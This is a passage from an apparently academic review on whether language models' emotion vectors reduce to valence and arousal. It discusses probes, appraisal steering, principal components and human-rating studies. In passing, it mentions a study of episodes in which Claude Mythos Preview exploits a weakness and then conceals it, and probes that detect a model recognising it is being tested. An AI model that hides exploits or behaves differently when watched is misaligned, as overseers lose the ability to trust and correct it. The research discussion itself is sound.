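Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, isolated the effect of wording more carefully, but for a different concept, whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of describing ordinary use, wrapped all 36 combinations around identical tasks, and computed a direction meant to detect this recognition from each combination in each of ten models.

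Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.37. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between a model's size and its score ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative depending on the wording. Differences between those models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores.

Gemma's emotion vectors, according to the reliability estimates given earlier, come out nearly the same from separate halves of the stories, but so did Noël's directions from separate halves of the tasks. A phrase or habit that the prompt introduces will appear in both halves, so high reliability isn't evidence that the part outside the valence–arousal plane is about emotion, though it is good evidence that this part isn't noise.

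Emotion vectors are probably less sensitive to wording than Noël's directions, because they average over many differently worded stories. But those stories still share one set of instructions and often one author. Authors can differ a lot under nearly the same instructions. In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, Apertus's stories averaged about 215 words and Gemma's about 144. To test the effect of the instructions, researchers could write several story prompts, some forbidding descriptions of the body, and see whether the difference between the "afraid" and "angry" vectors points in the same direction each time.

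### Is a threat part of fear?

One reply is that an emotion's typical situations are part of the concept of that emotion, not a confound. Understanding fear partly means knowing that threats cause it and that frightened people try to escape, and understanding anger partly means knowing that it responds to a wrong and often leads to retaliation. A researcher who removed everything a model associates with threats and wrongs would remove the concepts too, and might find no difference left between the two emotions.

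Whether one accepts this depends on one's theory of emotion. Russell treated causes and consequences as separate from the feeling, so on his view the remaining information is not affect. Appraisal theories hold that how someone interprets a situation helps make the emotion what it is. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) takes a similar view and notes that the same human emotion produces different patterns of activation in different people and contexts. If so, human fear would also fail a test that requires a component of fear to be the same in every situation.

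The reply works better for situations than for words. A researcher can reasonably count danger as part of the concept of fear, but not a stock phrase that one author uses in frightening scenes. Tests with new authors, new prompts and swapped names can remove the stock phrases while keeping the danger.

The Tylenol example also doesn't show that a vector represents fear rather than danger. The user is in danger but feels great, and the "terrified" vector rises anyway. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the rise as reflecting the model's assessment of the situation, not the emotion the user expresses. It could also reflect preparation for a worried reply, since the rise is largest just before Claude answers.

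*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) proposes a test using episodes in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploits a weakness and then conceals what it did. The paper argues that the vectors should stay active in both phases if they represent emotions that drive the behaviour, but only during the exploit if they represent the situation. Activity only during the exploit would be hard to interpret, because Sofroniew and colleagues found that their vectors follow the emotion relevant to the current passage and do not persistently track any character's state.

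Stories in which a character is in danger but not afraid, or afraid but not in danger, would give a clearer answer. A climber can be calm on a crumbling ledge, and someone with a phobia can be terrified of a harmless moth. A vector that represents fear should be higher for the moth story, and one that represents danger should be higher for the ledge story. Either result would be compatible with a dimension beyond valence and arousal, but a developer who monitors the "afraid" vector would need to know whether it measures fear or danger.

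## Which further dimensions have been proposed, in people and in models?

The most common proposal is control, also called dominance or potency, which is the best candidate for what separates anger from fear. It appears in studies of people and, less clearly, of language models. Other proposals include unpredictability, who caused the event, approach versus avoidance, and long lists of separate categories. No study seems to have shown that any of these improves on valence and arousal alone for identifying emotions in new text from a model's activations.

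A dimension that emerges without labels or ratings is more convincing than one fitted to them. A useful dimension should also separate emotions that have the same valence and arousal, and improve predictions on data not used to find it.

### Control ahead of arousal

*The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional* (Fontaine et al., 2007) studied how well 144 features applied to emotion words in three languages. The features covered appraisals (judgements about the event), bodily changes, expressions, action tendencies, subjective experience and attempts to regulate the emotion. It found that describing the words required four dimensions, listed here in order of importance: pleasantness, control, arousal and unpredictability.

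Arousal came third, so the two most important dimensions in these data are pleasantness and control. This is a serious problem for the view that arousal is the natural second axis, because the study concerns the meanings of emotion words, which are close to what an emotion vector represents.

The order of the dimensions depends on the features. Mehrabian's complaint about achievement applies here too, because a questionnaire with many items about power and coping will produce a large control dimension. But *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists a 2021 study by Fontaine and others that used 68 features and words in English, French or Indonesian, and again found four dimensions: valence, power, arousal and novelty. The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one questionnaire, though the two studies share a theory of which features matter.

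Control also passes the matched-pair test, at least in people's ratings, since Mehrabian put anger and fear at opposite ends of it.

Brain imaging has produced a similar result for the emotions that people attribute to others. In *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features*, Skerry and Saxe (2015) found that activity in brain regions used to reason about other minds distinguished between subtly different attributed emotions. Abstract features of the events that caused the emotions captured these patterns better than competing descriptions, including one based on valence and arousal. However, these features describe situations, so the result doesn't show whether the extra information belongs to the emotion or to its cause.

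Other brain regions may use a simpler map. *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* reports that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex represents emotion knowledge in a valence–arousal space, using a grid-like code that brains also use for physical space. The two findings are compatible because a brain can keep a two-dimensional map in one place and more detailed information in another, and a language model could do the same.

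### Twenty-seven dimensions or three, from the same videos

*Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (Cowen and Keltner, 2017) proposes the largest number of dimensions. Cowen and Keltner showed 2,185 short videos to 853 people. For each video, according to *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, which reanalysed the data, 9 to 17 people judged whether it evoked each of 34 emotions. Nine others rated it on 14 scales, including valence and arousal. Cowen and Keltner concluded that the reports contained 27 distinct categories, and that these captured people's experience better than the scales did.

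Yanting Han and Ralph Adolphs later collected ratings on 28 scales for the same videos and found three dimensions: valence, arousal, and one they called "generalizability". For emotions evoked by written narratives, explained variance dropped after the second dimension, suggesting only two dimensions.

Lin and colleagues, who include Han and Adolphs, attribute much of the disagreement to the teams' different criteria for keeping a dimension. Han and Adolphs kept the dimensions that explained most of the variance and held up in cross-validation. Cowen and Keltner kept every dimension that was statistically reliable, however little variance it explained. With 2,185 videos, a correlation of 0.042 is significant at the 5% level but accounts for less than 0.2% of the variance. Twenty-four extra dimensions of that size would add about 4% in total, so 27 dimensions could be reliable even if three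 explained nearly all the variance.

Han and Adolphs's criterion is closer to the variance claim, and Cowen and Keltner's is closer to the decoding claim. But a distinction that is reliable in the averages of many people's answers may still be too small to identify the emotion in a single text.

The number of dimensions found also depends on the form of the answers. Suppose videos evoke the eight states on Russell's circle equally often, and everyone chooses the correct label. If each label has a column that is 1 for its own videos and 0 for the rest, principal component analysis finds seven components of equal size, even though two numbers fix each video's place on the circle. If the same people instead rate the videos on 28 scales, each a mixture of pleasantness and arousal, two components explain all the variance.

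Many emotion categories can therefore fit in a two-dimensional space. Barrett and others have made the related objection that Cowen and Keltner's method favours measuring how well ratings fit categories chosen in advance over discovering underlying dimensions.

The same example shows why labels can seem to explain more than scales do. Linear regression on the eight labels predicts pleasantness and arousal perfectly, but the reverse regression explains only 29% of the variance in the labels. A fair comparison has to allow for nonlinear relations, because a rule that picks the nearest position on the circle would still get every label right from pleasantness and arousal.

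Finding only a few dimensions in the scale ratings would not establish the two-dimensional account either. If anger and fear differ only in control, and few of the scales or videos involve control, the difference will explain very little variance. Comparing matched pairs of videos avoids both problems. If people reliably give different labels to two videos that they rate as equally pleasant and equally arousing, valence and arousal must leave out some difference between the videos, however many dimensions there are in total.

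### Core affect as a reply

Defenders of valence and arousal can accept nearly all of this. Russell and Barrett meant the two dimensions to describe core affect, from which people construct emotions such as anger and fear. Lindquist and colleagues (2013) similarly question whether emotions are natural kinds, categories that exist independently of how people classify them. On this view, Fontaine's control dimension and Cowen and Keltner's categories describe the constructed emotions, which valence and arousal were not meant to identify.

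This is a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't support the claim that emotion vectors reduce to two dimensions, because the vectors come from whole passages and not only from descriptions of feelings. Lin and colleagues warn against confusing the experience of an emotion with the concept of it, and note that some theories give emotion concepts many more dimensions because these concepts flexibly include context. Someone who accepts core affect should therefore expect the reduction to fail for emotion concepts.

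Lin and colleagues use colour to introduce psychological spaces. The responses of three types of cone in the eye are enough to construct every colour that people can distinguish. Core affect is not enough to construct every emotion, because the same unpleasant, activated state can become anger or fear depending on what the person takes to be its cause. If language models represent emotions in a similar way, changing the represented cause while holding valence and arousal fixed should turn anger into fear, or fear into anger.

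### Changing who is responsible

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*. They used short descriptions of events that had made the writers feel one of 13 emotions. The writers had also rated each event on scales such as pleasantness, predictability and other-agency (how far someone else was responsible). For example, "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" is labelled pride and has the highest rating for pleasantness and the lowest for other-agency.

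For each appraisal *a*, Tak and colleagues trained a linear regression on the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. The regression weights give a direction **v**ₐ. They then removed everything that this direction shared with the directions for the other appraisals:

$$\mathbf{z}_a = (\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{P}_{-a})\,\mathbf{v}_a$$

Here **P**₋ₐ projects onto the span of the other appraisal directions. The remainder **z** for other-agency is perpendicular to the pleasantness direction, so adding it to the activations does not change the pleasantness regression's prediction at that layer. This is the residualization described earlier, applied to an appraisal instead of an emotion.

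When Tak and colleagues added the other-agency remainder at layer 9 of 16, the model answered "anger" more often, and subtracting it made "guilt" more common. Lowering pleasantness and other-agency together made "guilt" and "fear" more common and eliminated "anger". Lowering pleasantness and predictability together made "fear" more common relative to "anger". Changing agency or predictability therefore altered the balance between anger and fear, the standard pair of emotions matched on valence and arousal.

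This is some of the best evidence that appraisals capture something beyond valence. It is less clear that they capture something beyond valence and arousal together, because Tak and colleagues did not hold arousal fixed. A difference in arousal could explain part of the change from anger to guilt, since guilt is usually calmer. It is a less plausible explanation for the change from anger to fear.

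Other-agency can't fully explain the difference between anger and fear either. One event in the collection, "A housemate came at me with a knife", is labeled fear and has the highest possible rating for other-agency. The writer presumably had little control over the attack, which suggests that control and agency both help distinguish the two emotions.

Tak and colleagues fitted the directions to human ratings, so finding a direction for agency does not establish that agency is one of the model's main dimensions. They checked that the regressions predicted ratings for events left out of the fit, but not whether adding agency and predictability to valence and arousal improved the identification of emotions. They also acknowledge that appraisals may correlate with emotions in the model without causing them.

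The steering results are also narrow because they come from one small model and concern a single output, the word it chooses from a list of emotions. Tak and colleagues used only events that the model had already labelled correctly, although the models they tested agreed with the writers only about 40% of the time, compared with about half the time for people who read the descriptions. The effect also depended on the layer. Steering earlier layers gave implausible emotions, and steering later ones did very little.

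### Four axes in Llama

Tak and colleagues decided in advance which appraisals to look for. Reichman and colleagues instead looked for the main directions of variation in Llama 3.1 8B and named them afterwards. They took neutral sentences that a model had rewritten to express different emotions, averaged the activations over each sentence, and applied singular value decomposition to the centred results, which gives the same directions as principal component analysis. They then interpreted each component from the order in which it placed the emotions:

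| Component | Emotions towards one end | Emotions towards the other | Suggested meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | happy, surprise, excitement | anger, fear | valence |
| PC2 | happy, surprise | fear, sadness | dominance or control |
| PC3 | excitement, happy, envy | anger, fear | approach or avoidance |
| PC4 | happy, neutral | surprise, fear | arousal or urgency |

This order resembles Fontaine's, with control second and arousal further down. In Claude and Gemma, the second component matched arousal instead.

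The names given to the components are the weakest part of the result. Happy and fear are at opposite ends of all four components, so the order of emotions along each one could fit several names. The name "approach/avoidance" is especially doubtful for PC3, because anger is with fear at the avoidance end, whereas many psychologists associate anger with approach. The examples at the ends of PC2 include fear but not anger, so PC2 may separate the two, as a control dimension should. But the same is true of PC4, the supposed arousal axis.

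Correlating the components with human ratings would help, but nine emotions are too few for a convincing match. Random ratings of nine emotions have a correlation above 0.67 or below −0.67 with a given component about 5% of the time. Testing four components against five candidate scales takes 20 comparisons. If these were independent, at least one correlation that strong would occur by chance about 64% of the time.

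Reichman and colleagues have better evidence that the components are stable. The emotions fell in a similar order along each component across layers, with average rank correlations of 0.87 for PC1, 0.83 for PC2 and 0.80 for PC3. Some agreement is expected because each layer adds to the residual stream it receives. Averaged over datasets, emotion directions from the rewritten sentences also had cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.94 with directions from human-written text in five languages. Both findings suggest that the space is real, but they don't show that PC2 represents dominance.

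Reichman and colleagues call this space low-dimensional because it has far fewer dimensions than the activations, which have thousands. They used 50 components to compare datasets and 40 to steer the model, so their success doesn't show that two or even four dimensions are enough.

Dominance also seems harder for models to judge than valence or arousal. *E³mo-Bench* (2026) tests 16 models that accept images or video on perception questions about emotion categories, valence, arousal and dominance. The best result for dominance was more than 5% lower than the best results for valence and arousal, although guessing would have scored about the same on each. Qwen3.5-VL, one of the stronger models on dominance, was right about 54% of the time. The gap could mean that the models represent dominance less clearly, or that people agree less about it, which makes the answers used for scoring noisier.

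A better test of dominance would use Gemma's third component, which is nearly as large as its second. The 1977 ratings that Hollowell used for valence and arousal also include dominance, so he could correlate dominance with that component across the same 45 emotions. An even better test would predict dominance for emotions left out of the fit and then check whether the resulting axis separates angry from afraid on new stories.

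### Thirty components from 12 million judgements

The largest study of emotion dimensions in models uses their judgements rather than their activations. *Multimodal large language models converge on the human-like geometry of abstract emotion* (Du, Lu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 4 December 2026) collected over 12 million judgements about 2,180 of Cowen and Keltner's videos. In each trial, a model chose which of three videos differed most from the other two in emotional response. Qwen2-VL 7B made 7.1 million of these choices from the videos themselves, and Llama 3.1 70B made 5.5 million from written descriptions.

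Du and colleagues then gave each video *i* a list of 30 numbers, **x**ᵢ, chosen to predict the judgements. The model for the probability that *i* and *j* are the most similar pair among videos *i*, *j* and *k* is

$$P(i,j) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j}}{e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j}+e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_k}+e^{\mathbf{x}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}_k}}$$

All the numbers must be zero or positive, and a penalty keeps most of them small. Accuracy on judgements left out of the fit improved until there were about 30 components. The components correlated with human ratings of both the 34 emotion categories and the 14 affective scales, and many resembled a mixture of the two. In *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025), the study's preprint, 15 of Llama's components and 13 of Qwen's were mixed in this way. One of Llama's combined horror with a low rating on a scale called "upswing".

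The 30 components should not be counted as 30 independent emotional dimensions. Components can't be negative, so it takes two of them to describe the pleasant and unpleasant videos that a single valence axis could cover. The preprint also applied the method to judgements simulated from human ratings on the 14 scales, and again used 30 components, even though those 14 scales fully determined the judgements.

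In the preprint, three or four of Llama's components, and one to four of Qwen's, were enough to keep 95 to 99% of the accuracy. According to the text, these were the most important components for each video, so they could differ between videos and cover many dimensions in total. But according to a figure caption, they were principal components, which all the videos would share, and the judgements would then be nearly as low-dimensional as Han and Adolphs's ratings. The two readings lead to opposite conclusions about the reduction to valence and arousal, so it would be worth repeating the analysis with shared components and reporting the accuracy for exactly two of them.

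The judgements used no emotion labels as supervision, which is a strength. Changde Du explains in *硅基生命？* ("Silicon-based life?"; Zhao, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, that a model asked directly for labels may only repeat what it learned in training. But the prompts in the preprint told the models to describe their emotional response to each video before choosing. A model could write "fear" for two videos and "amusement" for the third, then compare those words. The categories could therefore enter through the model's descriptions even though the researchers never supplied them.

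The components distinguish many emotions. When 27 emotion categories were ranked by how close their averages were to each video, the correct category was in the top three 72% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen, compared with about 11% for guessing among equally common categories. Qwen also had one component associated with anger and disappointment and another with fear and a lack of safety, which suggests that it separates anger from fear, the standard pair matched on valence and arousal. However, the preprint counted a component as interpretable if it correlated with any human rating at more than 0.1, a threshold equivalent to 1% of the variance, so a component's name alone is weak evidence that it represents that emotion.

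Du and colleagues also compared the components with brain scans of five people who had watched the videos. Qwen's components predicted activity at least as well as human ratings did in regions such as the temporoparietal junction, which is involved in social cognition. Zhao reports that the association remained after controlling for visual, motion and general semantic content.

This result comes closest to showing predictive value beyond valence and arousal, since the human ratings included both. But only 9 to 17 people rated each video, while each video appeared in nearly 10,000 of Qwen's judgements. The components may therefore predict brain activity better because they are less noisy rather than because they contain more dimensions. A test could separate these explanations by estimating valence and arousal from as many judgements as the components, then checking whether adding the components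 improves the prediction.

A more basic limitation for the question about emotion vectors is that similarity judgements are behaviour. They show which distinctions a model can make when asked to compare emotions, but not whether the same distinctions are present in its activations while it writes code or answers a question, which is when a monitor would read them. Du and colleagues chose to use outputs so that they could study models whose activations are not public.

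Llama 3.1's activations are public, so researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence. They could run the video descriptions through the model without asking about emotion, train probes on the activations to predict the 30 components, and test the probes on held-out descriptions. If the probes predicted the anger and fear components accurately among videos with equal valence and arousal, a monitor that reads activations could also use the distinctions found in the model's judgements.
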